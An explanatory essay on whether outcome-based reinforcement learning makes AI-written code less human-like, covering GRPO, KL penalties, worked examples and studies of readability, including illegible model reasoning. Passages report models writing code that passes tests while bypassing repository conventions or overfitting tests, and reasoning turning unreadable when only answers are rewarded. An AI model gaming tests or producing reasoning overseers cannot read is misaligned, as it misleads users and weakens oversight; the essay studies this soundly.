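# Does outcome-based training make AI-written code unlike human code?

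## What outcome-based training is, and what counts as unlike human code

A coding model is a large language model (a system that generates text one piece at a time) trained to write software. It first learns to imitate existing code, most of which people wrote. Many developers then add outcome-based training, a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on a program's result, usually whether it passes tests, and not on its wording or layout. This means the model isn't directly rewarded for writing code that looks human. Whether its code stops looking human as a result depends partly on which human code it is compared with.

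### From imitation to reward

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model reads text as tokens (short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket) and learns to predict each token from those before it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the objective as maximum likelihood. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to raise that product over a vast body of writing. The model learns many human coding habits this way, such as using `i` for a counter. *CODERL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) points out that pretraining fits the text of programs, whereas correctness depends on what happens when they run, and the model gets no feedback from tests at this stage.

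The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a smaller set of chosen examples. For models meant to work on whole projects, these examples are often recordings of a complete job. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes running multi-step coding tasks in a tool called OpenCode and recording the edits, commands and test results, so that the model would learn the cycle of editing, running and testing. Because a model rather than a person makes the edits in such recordings, fine-tuning can move a model somewhat away from human code before training uses any reward.

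Outcome-based training is usually the last stage of training. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) calls fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from execution feedback the dominant way to build coding agents, though this order isn't required and some developers skip fine-tuning. The reference model is the model just before outcome-based training, and any change this stage causes is relative to that model.

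### One task through the last stage

Suppose a model is asked to write `first_repeat`, a function that returns the first value in a list that repeats an earlier one, or `None` if no value repeats. The model writes several programs, which differ because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Jiang and colleagues sample eight programs per problem, run each against the problem's tests, and give a reward of 1 to a program that passes all of them and 0 to any other.

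What happens next depends on the algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same task:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If three of the eight programs pass, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing program scores about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. If only one passes, it scores about +2.65. The only passing program in a group is therefore reinforced about twice as strongly as one of three, whether its code is strange or ordinary. If all eight pass or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

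The training step then changes the weights to make the tokens of programs with positive scores more probable in their contexts and the tokens of programs with negative scores less probable. To restrain this change, training limits the size of each step and often adds a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a program receives the same score, so the line that made the program correct gets no more credit than a variable name, a comment or a blank line.

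That crude division of credit affects the form of code. Training strengthens any coding habit that correlates with success, even if the correlation is accidental and no one rewards the habit itself. A habit unrelated to success will appear in passing and failing programs alike, so the pushes for and against it should roughly cancel over many groups.

Developers train in different ways. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled sixteen answers per question and checked contest programs against a predefined set of tests. Kwai's team, in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), used PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average. The Cursor Research Team leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), that division would greatly magnify small differences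 in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

### Two programs, one reward

Here is a version of `first_repeat` that most Python programmers would recognise as ordinary:

```python
def first_repeat(values):
    """Return the first value that has already appeared, or None."""
    seen = set()
    for value in values:
        if value in seen:
            return value
        seen.add(value)
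    return None
```

And here is a packed version:

```python
def first_repeat(v):
    s=set();return next((x for x in v if x in s or s.add(x)),None)
```

Both versions return 1 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 3 and `None` for an empty list. Both keep a set of the values so far and check each new value against it. In the packed version, `s.add(x)` stores the value and returns `None`, which Python treats as false, so the same expression records each new value and rejects it. A reader has to stop and work this out. If the two versions appeared in the same group of eight, they would earn the same reward and the same score.

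Tests of behaviour cannot distinguish between programs that produce the same output for every input. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) survey more than fifty papers on reinforcement learning for software. They recommend execution as the primary reward for code generation wherever tests are available, but they note that a program can behave correctly and still be hard to understand.

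### From single functions to repositories

A function of a few lines leaves little room for design. Much current training instead uses whole repositories (the complete set of files in a software project). The model works in an agent loop, in which it edits files, runs commands, reads the results and tries again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools and carries out its commands. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a set-up in which the model receives a request and a codebase in an isolated container. It can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the codebase or the web. A hard job may take hundreds of these tool calls. The result is the state of the files at the end, so a single reward covers a long chain of decisions about where to look, what to change and when to stop.

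*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers produce such tasks in bulk. An AI agent picks a working feature in an open-source project, deletes the code that implements it, and describes how the feature should behave. It then runs the original code to get the correct outputs and builds tests from them. The tests stay outside the model's environment until grading. A task is kept only if the tests fail without the feature and pass with the original code, and a later filter drops tasks on which a strong model's attempts all pass or all fail. This process produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases. In training, the model made 32 attempts at each task, with a reward of 1 or 0. The original solutions have a median length of 142 lines, and about two thirds of them touch at least two files.

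Ye and colleagues tried to leave the form of the solution open. An agent reviewed every check in the tests for demands that the description did not support, such as exact wording or a particular internal structure, and replaced those with checks on behaviour. If the description requires a certain type of error, the tests check the type but not the message. The model chooses its own helper functions and algorithms. This is good practice, since tests should accept correct solutions even when they are unfamiliar. It also means that the model gets no more reward for laying out the feature as a human would than for using any other layout that works.

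In a repository, unlike in a contest problem, a programmer must choose whether to use the code that is already there. The Kwai team counted a change as correct only if it passed all the tests, but when it replayed runs at scale, it found recurring low-quality patterns, including changes that bypassed the repository's existing mechanisms. The team judged passing tests necessary but not sufficient for a good training example, and filtered its recorded runs accordingly.

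### Style, structure and algorithm

The claim that code is unlike human code is vague unless it specifies how the code differs. One kind of difference is surface style, which covers naming, spacing, comments and layout. For example, a variable might be named `seen` or `s`, and the code might or might not include a comment explaining it. An automatic formatter can remove some of these differences without changing what the code does. It would put the two statements in the packed version of `first_repeat` on separate lines and add the missing spaces, but it would not restore the names or the comment.

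Program structure is the division of code into functions, modules, data structures and error-handling paths. A programmer could put the same scan into a `RepeatFinder` class, with a method that accepts one value at a time and its own error type for invalid input. The code could still pass every test, but the project would have another component that someone must understand and maintain, and no formatter could remove it.

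The algorithm is the method the code uses to compute its result. A version of `first_repeat` could compare each value with every earlier one instead of using the set. On a list of 10,000 different values, that takes about 50 million comparisons, while the set needs 10,000 lookups. Both methods pass ordinary tests, but the slow one may fail a test with a time limit. An outcome reward can therefore influence the choice of algorithm directly, which it can't do for variable names.

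The boundaries between the levels are not perfectly sharp. The packed version, for example, folds a loop into one expression, which changes more than layout but leaves the division into functions untouched. The levels still need separate measurement, because little can be inferred about one from evidence about another. An early study, *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024), trained classifiers to tell ChatGPT-3.5's code from human code, then ran both kinds of code through the same formatter. Accuracy fell only slightly, so layout was not the main difference. The main difference could still be in surface style rather than structure or algorithm, because a formatter doesn't change names or the wording of comments.

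### Which human code?

People write code differently for different purposes. Someone in a programming contest writes code to pass an automatic judge before a deadline. A scientist exploring data may need a script for only one afternoon, while a library that thousands of projects depend on goes through review and years of fixes.

Code in notebooks (documents that mix code with text and results, popular for data analysis) differs measurably from code in scripts. *A Large-Scale Comparison of Python Code in Jupyter Notebooks and Scripts* (Grotov, Titov and colleagues, 2022) compared 847,881 notebooks with 465,776 Python files from much-starred projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The notebooks had 1.4 times as many style problems, and their code was structurally simpler but more entangled. *Better Code, Better Sharing* (2019) had earlier found a wider gap. Using a checker for Python's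 official style guide, it found about 36 errors per hundred lines in notebooks and about 13 per hundred in separate scripts from related repositories. Some of these errors are not really faults. Grotov and colleagues note that checkers flag a line that only names a value as useless, but people write such lines in notebooks to display the value.

So if a model's code broke the style guide in 20 lines out of a hundred, the same code would look careless compared with the scripts and tidy compared with the notebooks.

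Research on detecting AI-written code has the same problem. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) collected over a million samples from general software, contest solutions and research code. The contest solutions tend to be simple and self-contained, while the research code lacks modularity. A detector trained to tell human from machine code in general software scored 99.3 out of 100 on general software but 53.7 on contest solutions. One trained on contest solutions scored 98.3 on contest solutions and 49.6 on general software. (The measure is F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. If human and machine samples are about equally common, a score near 50 is little better than guessing.) Models also write differently for different tasks, so differences in human code don't fully explain the drop, but it is still evidence against a fixed signature of human code that holds across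 settings. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test with two million examples from 77 models, found that detectors were still far below practical usability, particularly on unfamiliar languages and domains.

The best remedy is to match the human sample to the model's. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pair each piece of probable AI code with human code from the same repository, in the same language, from as near a folder as possible and, where they can, of similar length. The human code dates from after the project had settled down but before the first sign of AI use in the repository. The date matters because recent code labelled human may include a lot of AI output, and Orel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not screen theirs for it. With this matching, Mao and colleagues find fairly small differences,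 smaller than laboratory studies had reported. This may be partly because AI code in a repository is code that a developer decided to keep.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Even a well-matched comparison of model code with human code cannot show what outcome-based training did, because any difference may come from pretraining, the fine-tuning examples, the user's instructions or the harness. For example, a model that comments its code more heavily than people do may have learned this from fine-tuning examples in which an assistant explains itself, before it was ever rewarded for passing a test.

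Comparing code meant for readers with code that nobody will read can also mislead. An agent at work produces many commands and small scripts just to find out how a project behaves, and it may discard all of them before it hands over a result. The proper comparison for these is people's scratch files, which are also messy. The same caution applies to the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. DeepSeek-AI reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained on results with no fine-tuning beforehand, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. This is good evidence that text can become less readable when the reward covers only the answer, but much weaker evidence about finished programs. Reasoning does sometimes end up in the code, as when the Cursor team saw Composer 2 begin to leave long stretches of it in comments during training.

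Isolating the effect of training requires comparing the same model before and after it, on the same tasks and with the same instructions, harness and sampling settings. Ye and colleagues measured ability this way, and found that the pass rate of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on DeepSWE, a set of repository tasks, rose from 10.0% to 21.7% after training. The same design works for the form of the code, with measures of style, structure and algorithm in place of pass rates, but the rise in ability complicates the comparison. The trained model solves tasks that the earlier one could not, and harder tasks may need longer or more intricate code. It is fairer to compare only working programs, on tasks that both versions can solve.

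To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the comparison must also start from the model as it was just before that training began. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an existing model, by further pretraining on code, a short round of fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Comparing Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 would measure the combined effect of all three steps. Even with the right starting point, the reward may include more than results. Cursor also rewards coding style, and OpenAI (2025) says it trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, to produce code that closely mirrors human style. Studying such a product can show how the whole reward changed its code, but can't isolate the effect of the tests.

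## The case that optimised code will leave human conventions behind

Nir Shavit, a professor of computer science at MIT, gives the boldest recent statement of this view in MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026). He grants that today's tools write clean, readable code, and attributes this to their training on human-written code. He expects this to end as models train to optimise as well as to imitate. They "will shed our habits of clarity and structure", he writes, and find shortcuts that work well but are very hard to read. He cites chess and Go as precedents, where he says programs first imitated human play and then moved beyond it by playing millions of games against themselves.

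Programs would then become what Shavit calls algorithmic objects. People could test how such an object behaves, but its inner workings would be largely impenetrable, and studying them would take a lot of effort and might teach us little. AI tools would determine whether it was correct, fast and safe. Programmers now write comments and keep code readable so that someone else can maintain it later. Shavit thinks this effort will no longer be worthwhile, because the AI that wrote the code can always analyse or change it.

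That last point is weaker than it looks, because a model starting a new session has no memory of writing the code. Unless it saved notes, it has to read the files much as a newcomer would. If clear names and comments help it do so, readability is still useful even with no human reader.

Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer who says he hasn't written code by hand for two years, gives a different reason why code need not suit human readers. Huntley (2026), in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, argues that for forty years people designed computing around a human reader, writer or operator, but code no longer needs to be readable because a model can explain it on request. His example is a short, deliberately obfuscated function in Haskell, a language many programmers find hard. Asked to explain the function for a child, with Python as a reference, a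 model can describe how it sorts a string's letters alphabetically by reversing the string and then repeatedly swapping neighbouring letters.

The explanation is useful, but it contains a mistake. The Python version that Huntley prints has a helper that is supposed to report whether any letters moved, but the variable that stores the answer, `moved`, is true when nothing moved. The program still works because the code that uses the value treats it as meaning "done". A reader who relied on the explanation to change the program could easily get this backwards, and would have to go back to the code to find out. Huntley is also making a claim about what people need from software rather than predicting what training does to code. He obfuscated his example by hand, so it can't show that models drift towards such code by themselves.

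One company already works roughly as Shavit expects. Justin McCarthy, co-founder of StrongDM, which makes access-management and security software, set his AI team two rules: humans must not write code, and humans must not review it. StrongDM compares its code to the "opaque weights" of a machine-learning model and infers whether it is correct only from its external behaviour. According to Simon Willison, a developer who saw a demonstration, the team built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it could test its software at volumes far beyond what the real services allow. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the practice inverts how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. StrongDM's example shows that a business can stop reading its code, but it isn't evidence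 that the code has become hard to read.

### The argument in steps

Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. Tests of behaviour give no credit for form.
2. Readable form costs something, in tokens or in effort.
3. Training gives up whatever is costly and earns no reward.
4. So, with enough training, the human form of code erodes.

Tests don't measure the form of code, almost by definition, as the two versions of `first_repeat` showed. Whether a particular developer rewards only passing tests is an empirical question. The opening premise is partly false for Composer 2 and codex-1, because their developers also trained them for style.

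Whether training penalises readable code is an empirical question. Under a simple pass-or-fail reward, adding a docstring carries no penalty. A penalty arises if the developer deducts reward for length, or if an output limit cuts off long attempts before they finish. The effect of readability on an agent's effort is less clear. A tidy design might require more edits and create more chances to break something, but it might also save work later in the same task.

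How reliably training removes features that lower the reward is also an empirical question. It depends on how hard and how long the developer trains, the strength of the KL penalty, and whether the model ever tries the packed style. GRPO can only reinforce programs the model has written, so if a model produces the packed style once in a million attempts, training will rarely have an example to reinforce.

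A convention may also drift if no reward holds it in place, even when following it has no disadvantage. A comment on the forum post *the unintelligibility is ours* applies this argument to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which wrote odd phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. The commenter doubts that this was an efficient code, since such a code would be unlikely to repeat the same word, and suggests that o3's writing changed because nothing kept it humanlike.

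If a penalty during training drives the change, code should become shorter and denser in every run that applies the penalty. If drift drives it, code should develop oddities that bring no advantage and vary from run to run.

### What chess and Go can support

Optimisation has produced good play that people had missed in centuries of studying chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that started from random play and was given only the rules of each game. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in all three games, and it beat a world-champion program in each. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review, describes its playing styles as unconventional and different from established human strategies.

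Shavit oversimplifies the history. *Learning to Play* (2026) records that earlier strong programs for chess and shogi searched through possible moves and judged positions with game-specific heuristics, so they were not imitating human players. Go fits his account better, because AlphaGo, an ancestor of AlphaZero, learned from human games before it improved through self-play. AlphaGo is also a more helpful precedent for him than AlphaZero, because coding models start from human examples too. AlphaZero learned without them, so it had no human habits to lose.

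A win in Go is also stronger evidence of a good move than a passed test is of a good program. The rules of Go determine exactly who won, so a strange move that reliably wins is a good move. Tests check a program on a limited set of inputs, and a strange program that passes may be wrong on all the others. So some of the strange code a model learns to write could come from fitting the tests too closely, rather than from finding a better way to program.

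The biggest difference between Go and code is that every move in Go is readable. A move is a stone on one of 361 points, so anybody can copy AlphaZero's games onto a board. When grandmasters struggle to explain a computer's move, they can see what the move is but have trouble finding the reason for it. *limits to legibility*, an essay on transparent reasoning, draws this distinction within AlphaGo. The program's search is easy to follow because it is a sequence of board positions, but its neural network gives only something like a feeling about each position, based on a huge number of past games.

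The software counterpart would be a program in plain Python, with well-chosen names, whose method nobody can explain. So the analogy with games gives some support to the idea that models will find surprising algorithms, though systems rewarded for speed, such as AlphaDev, test that idea more directly. The analogy gives almost no support to the idea that names, comments and layout will deteriorate. The placement of a stone can always affect the result, so games have nothing like a variable name, which can change without affecting the score. To learn what training does to features that don't affect the reward, we have to look at text.

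### Illegible reasoning

When the reward covers only a model's answer, nobody grades how readable its reasoning is, just as nobody grades how readable a program is when the reward covers only its results.

A widely discussed test gave 14 models very hard science questions from the GPQA-Diamond set and had another model, GPT-4o, score how illegible their reasoning was. Ten were reasoning models, and all of these except the six Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning before giving a legible answer. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek trained R1, almost never wrote illegibly. The four reasoning models that sometimes did came from only two developers, which limits how far the result generalises.

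The experimenter also tested whether the strange text was useful. When one model, QwQ, had its reasoning cut off where it became illegible and had to answer from what was left, incorrect answers rose by 36%. But across 100 attempts at each question, the legibility of QwQ's reasoning had almost no correlation with whether its answer was right (about 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The strange passages seemed to help somewhat, but QwQ did about as well when it reasoned in plain language.

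Part of this evidence has since failed to replicate. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment with the same code but used a different company to host the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to about 2.3, and no answer scored above 5, whereas 29% had scored above 7 in the original test. The share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. The most likely explanation is that the first host was running the model badly, which produced the gibberish. The researcher who ran the original test accepted that faulty set-ups had contaminated the results, though he thought the findings for the Qwen models might be less affected. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that illegible reasoning does occur in OpenAI's models but is hard to reproduce in open ones, and warns that models are imperfect judges of it.

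*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* tried to produce the effect by training two small models on mathematics problems with GRPO and varying the pressures on them. Nonsense appeared mainly when the models sampled tokens with a lot of added randomness. Even then, the steps that solved the problem usually stayed in plain language, separated by junk that the models had learned to ignore.

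The project's length budgets test the claim about cost most directly. The researchers hoped that a tight budget would push a model into compressed, unreadable reasoning that was still effective, but they found no good example of it. In a short run, a nominal budget of 10 tokens cut responses to about 270 tokens with little loss of accuracy (86.5%, against 88.8% with a budget of 500). In a longer run with shrinking budgets, responses fell to about 180 tokens and accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. The models shortened their reasoning without inventing a denser language, though the researchers acknowledge that larger models might succeed.

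These results also weaken a broader argument. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, argues that strong reinforcement learning stops selecting among the human-like characters a model learned in pretraining and instead pushes the model towards whatever earns reward, human-like or not. The post's main evidence is that reasoning becomes less readable under such training. That may well be true of o3, but one model is weak evidence for a claim about models in general.

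### Hard-to-read prose

Prose for users is a closer comparison, because it is written for someone to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. They counted features that earlier research links to slower or harder reading, such as rare word pairs, long strings of nouns, and inanimate subjects with verbs that usually describe living things.

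The comparison texts were human writing, including 2,934 well-marked student essays, and paraphrases made by translating each sentence into Japanese and back. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word pairs and more lifeless subjects than people did. Most of the models' text also lost difficult features in translation, so a plainer wording had been available. Translation favours common wording whatever the source, but text from the older and simpler models changed much less, which suggests that this bias doesn't fully explain the result.

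In the open model Olmo 3, the effects grew from the base version to the version trained to follow instructions, and again to the reasoning version. That fits the idea that later training makes prose harder to read, though the versions differ in more than outcome-based training. The trend also isn't fixed, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons. The study measured features associated with difficulty but didn't time or test any readers.

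Clark and colleagues then tested a possible cause. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. It could get the same credit for a longer or a shorter wording, for example "the book that the professor wrote" or "the book the professor wrote". In some runs, the reward also fell by a fixed amount for every token. The team did 24 runs, using three random seeds for each combination of four per-token penalty sizes with and without a KL penalty.

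Without a KL penalty, every run that penalised token use ended up choosing the short form over 98% of the time for both trained constructions with an optional "that". People use both forms, depending on context. With a KL penalty, the shift was more gradual. The shift also spread to optional-"that" phrases absent from training. Of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted, and only without the KL penalty.

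The runs with neither a token charge nor a KL penalty finished anywhere from 0% to 100% short forms, depending on the random seed. The drift version of the argument predicts this, because with no reward for either form and nothing to hold the model in place, it could end up at either extreme by accident.

Clark and colleagues also give a formula for where training with both a token charge and a KL penalty would end if it ran to its ideal limit. For two outputs that earn the same credit for the task:

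log(new odds of short over long) = log(old odds) + λΔ/β

Here Δ is the number of tokens saved, λ is the length penalty per token, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the packed version of `first_repeat` saves 20 tokens, and the reference model writes it once for every thousand plain versions. With λ at 0.01 and β at 0.04, the last term is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. The trained model would then write about one packed version for every seven plain ones. Doubling λ would raise that to about 22 packed versions for every plain one. If λ were zero, the last term would be zero and the odds would match the reference model's.

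The numbers are only illustrative, since a developer would probably set a much smaller penalty for long programs and real training stops well short of the limit. But the formula shows that, under a KL penalty, training erodes readability only if readable code receives less reward than the alternative, not merely because readability goes unrewarded. When readable code does receive less reward, even a strong human habit can give way.

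This experiment and the one on length budgets are compatible. A model can drop an optional "that" without making the sentence incorrect, but it needs its steps of arithmetic. Comments and long names in code are probably in between. Code can pass its tests without them, but a model that has to return to its own code over hundreds of tool calls might need them.

### Why code may behave differently

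None of this is evidence about code itself, because Clark and colleagues removed code blocks before their analysis and did not study the models' changes to files in the coding sessions. The obvious objection to the analogy is that code has to run and fit with other code, while private reasoning doesn't. A model can write a meaningless word in the middle of its reasoning, ignore it and still reach the right answer, but such a word in the middle of a Python function usually stops the program. Code in a repository must also call existing functions by their exact names and return what other files expect.

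The reply is convincing against the claim that code will become gibberish, but much less so against the claim that it will become compressed. Even in the original 14-model test, which a rerun later cast doubt on, the strange text appeared only in the reasoning, and the final answers were legible. But the compressed version of `first_repeat` runs, and other files can call it in the usual way. If training penalises token use, the need for code to run will not stop a model from dropping the longer names or the comment.

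## The case that pretraining on human code keeps the output human-like

Outcome-based training starts with a model that learned to code mainly from people, so most of the attempts it rewards at first look like something a person might write. If training only selects among such attempts, the trained model should still write human-like programs, but more of them should work.

This argument holds only if training roughly preserves the balance between different ways of writing a correct program and doesn't lead the model to ways of writing that it would never have tried before. The question of balance can be answered partly with mathematics, because an exact formula describes where training with a KL penalty would end in the ideal limit.

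### What a KL penalty preserves

The reference model's prior is how likely it is to write each possible program. If it writes a plain loop in 60% of its attempts at a task and a packed one-line version in 2%, its prior favours the loop by 30 to 1.

The penalty depends on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the prior. For each program the trained model writes, divide its new probability by its old one and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the model now often writes programs that used to be rare. Training with the penalty tries to maximise

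J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the trained model's distribution over programs, π_ref is the prior, and β is the strength of the penalty. If r(y) is the expected reward of a program y, the distribution that maximises J is

π∗(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula so that the reward stands alone: r(y) = β log(π∗(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this into J, and the prior cancels out, leaving

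J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π∗)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π∗. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar short proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a way of updating beliefs, in which the reference model supplies the starting beliefs and the reward serves as new evidence.

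Dividing the formula for one program by the formula for another removes Z:

new ratio of a to b = old ratio of a to b × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If two programs earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 for any β above zero, so their ratio doesn't change. The formula Clark and colleagues used for optional words is the special case in which the reward gap comes entirely from saved tokens.

When the rewards differ, the prior still matters, but the ratio changes exponentially with the reward gap. A modest gap can therefore outweigh a strong prior if β is small.

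### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a task is to read dates from a file, and the harness grades each attempt on freshly drawn files, some of which may contain malformed lines. The reference model might write an idiomatic program, meaning one written the way an experienced programmer normally would (prior probability 0.60), a defensive one with extra checks on the input (0.10), a compressed one (0.02), or one that always fails (0.28). An attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

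| Case | Idiomatic | Defensive | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (the other 28% fail) | 60% | 10% | 2% |
| (a) All three always pass, β = 0.1 | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| (b) Pass rates of 0.80, 0.95 and 0.80, β = 0.1 | 56% | 42% | 2% |
| (c) As (b), with a charge of 0.0005 per token | 70% | 19% | 10% |
| (d) As (c), with β = 0.03 | 15% | 13% | 72% |

In case (a), the formula multiplies the weight of every passing program by exp(10), or about 22,000, and leaves the failing program's weight unchanged. After the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the failing program's weight is almost zero, and the three passing programs keep their original proportions of 30 to 5 to 1.

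Case (b) adds the malformed lines. The defensive program handles most of them and passes 95% of the time, while the idiomatic and compressed programs pass 80%. The reward gap of 0.15 is 1.5 times β, which multiplies the odds of defensive over idiomatic code by about 4.5. Defensive code grows from a tenth of the attempts to more than two fifths, although nobody rewarded the extra checks themselves. Compressed code gains nothing over idiomatic code because the two pass equally often.

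In case (c), the idiomatic program is 1,000 tokens long, the defensive one 1,200, the compressed one 700 and the failing one 1,000. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, the average rewards for the three working programs become 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45 respectively. This is a large penalty, equal to half the value of a pass for the idiomatic program. The share of compressed code rises to about 10%, but the share of idiomatic code also rises, from 56% to 70%, because the penalty is largest for the long defensive program. A per-token penalty can therefore make both plainer and denser code more common.

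Case (d) differs only in having a weaker penalty, but compressed code now dominates. Its advantage of 0.15 over idiomatic code is now five times β, which multiplies its odds by 148, enough to overcome a prior of 30 to 1 against it. Compressed code overtakes idiomatic code when β falls below about 0.044. A weak penalty doesn't favour compression by itself, though. If the deduction for tokens is removed and β stays at 0.03, defensive code has a 96% share.

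The example treats each row as a single program whose result varies with the file it receives. A real style covers many programs, most of which either always pass or always fail a fixed set of tests. A model that could distinguish the two would keep the passing programs of every style, and defensive code would reach only about 16% in case (b). The larger shift, to 42%, applies to a model that can't predict which of its programs will fail and can avoid failures only by changing style. This suggests that training should encourage defensive habits most on tasks where the model is least able to predict whether its code will pass.

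*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* also asks when training becomes strong enough to override habits from pretraining. In this ideal case, the formula implies that the model follows a habit less than half the time once the reward gap divided by β exceeds the logarithm of the prior odds in the habit's favour.

By that standard, many real penalties are very weak. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) used a β of 0.001 by default when training small models on mathematics problems. With that value, a reward gap of 0.0034 cancels a preference of 30 to 1. Either a pass rate one third of a percentage point higher or a deduction of about 0.00001 for each of the 300 tokens that the compressed program saves would create that gap. This comparison is rough because developers scale the penalty in different ways. Still, under a penalty this weak, a habit that consistently earns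 less reward can survive only because training ends before the ideal limit.

### Training without the penalty

Some developers drop the penalty altogether, including the team behind DeepCoder-14B, an open coding model from 2025. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also removed it from its main comparison of training methods, to avoid constraining what the model could learn.

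Without the penalty, the best possible model writes only the program with the highest expected reward. That is the defensive program in case (b) and the compressed one in case (c), however rare they were at the start. If all working programs earn the same reward, as in case (a), any mixture of them is equally good, and the one the model ends up with depends on how training proceeds.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that training tends towards the mixture closest to the starting model. Removing every failing program from the prior and rescaling the rest gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the prior among all those that always pass. In the worked example, this distribution is 83%, 14% and 3%, the same as case (a). They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, policy-gradient training (which includes PPO and GRPO) with a pass-or-fail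 reward reaches the closest always-passing distribution that the model can represent, even without a KL penalty.

Their experiments fit this idea. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Some runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and others used supervised fine-tuning. When the two methods reached similar skill on the new task, the GRPO models kept almost all of their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned models lost a good deal. Those abilities included solving the short Python problems in HumanEval.

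To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task. Two trained the model on its own answers and two on answers from elsewhere, and one method of each kind also used wrong answers. Training on the model's own answers changed it less, whether or not wrong answers were included, so the difference seems to come from the source of the answers. Fine-tuning can make a model imitate any text its developer chooses, while reinforcement learning mostly makes the model repeat the better parts of what it already writes.

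This is good evidence that outcome-based training changes a model less than fine-tuning does, but weaker evidence about the form of code. None of the models were trained to write programs, and the team measured distance and retained skills rather than style. They also say they don't know whether the pattern holds in frontier models. The theorem covers only pass-or-fail rewards, so it doesn't apply once a token penalty or a time limit gives one working program a higher reward than another.

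Even when programs earn equal rewards, real training may change their proportions, as Clark and colleagues found in runs without a token penalty or a KL penalty. A simplified example suggests why. Suppose the model stores one adjustable number for each program, and a higher number means a higher probability. Training raises a passing program's number each time the model samples it, so the numbers for common programs rise faster. With the priors of the worked example, the idiomatic program's number would at first rise 30 times as fast as the compressed one's, although both pass. The more common form would gain probability at the expense of the less common one. If two forms start out about equally common, chance in the early samples could determine which becomes dominant.

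This kind of drift poses little threat to conventional code. A model that learned from people will usually start out writing mostly conventional code, and the drift would strengthen that tendency. But the model would probably write in fewer of the ways that people do.

PPO and GRPO also slow the change by limiting how much a model can learn from one batch of attempts. Zhao and colleagues set the limit at 20%, so once a token had become 20% more likely than it was when the model wrote the batch, that batch stopped raising its probability. But the limit applies afresh to each new batch, so increases can compound. Nineteen successive rises of 20% would multiply a token's probability by about 32. DeepCoder's developers also loosened the limit on increases to encourage the model to explore.

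Developers can also end training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen level, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports often has much the same effect as an explicit KL penalty. Under GRPO, the model also stops learning from tasks it solves on every attempt.

### One format crowds out the rest

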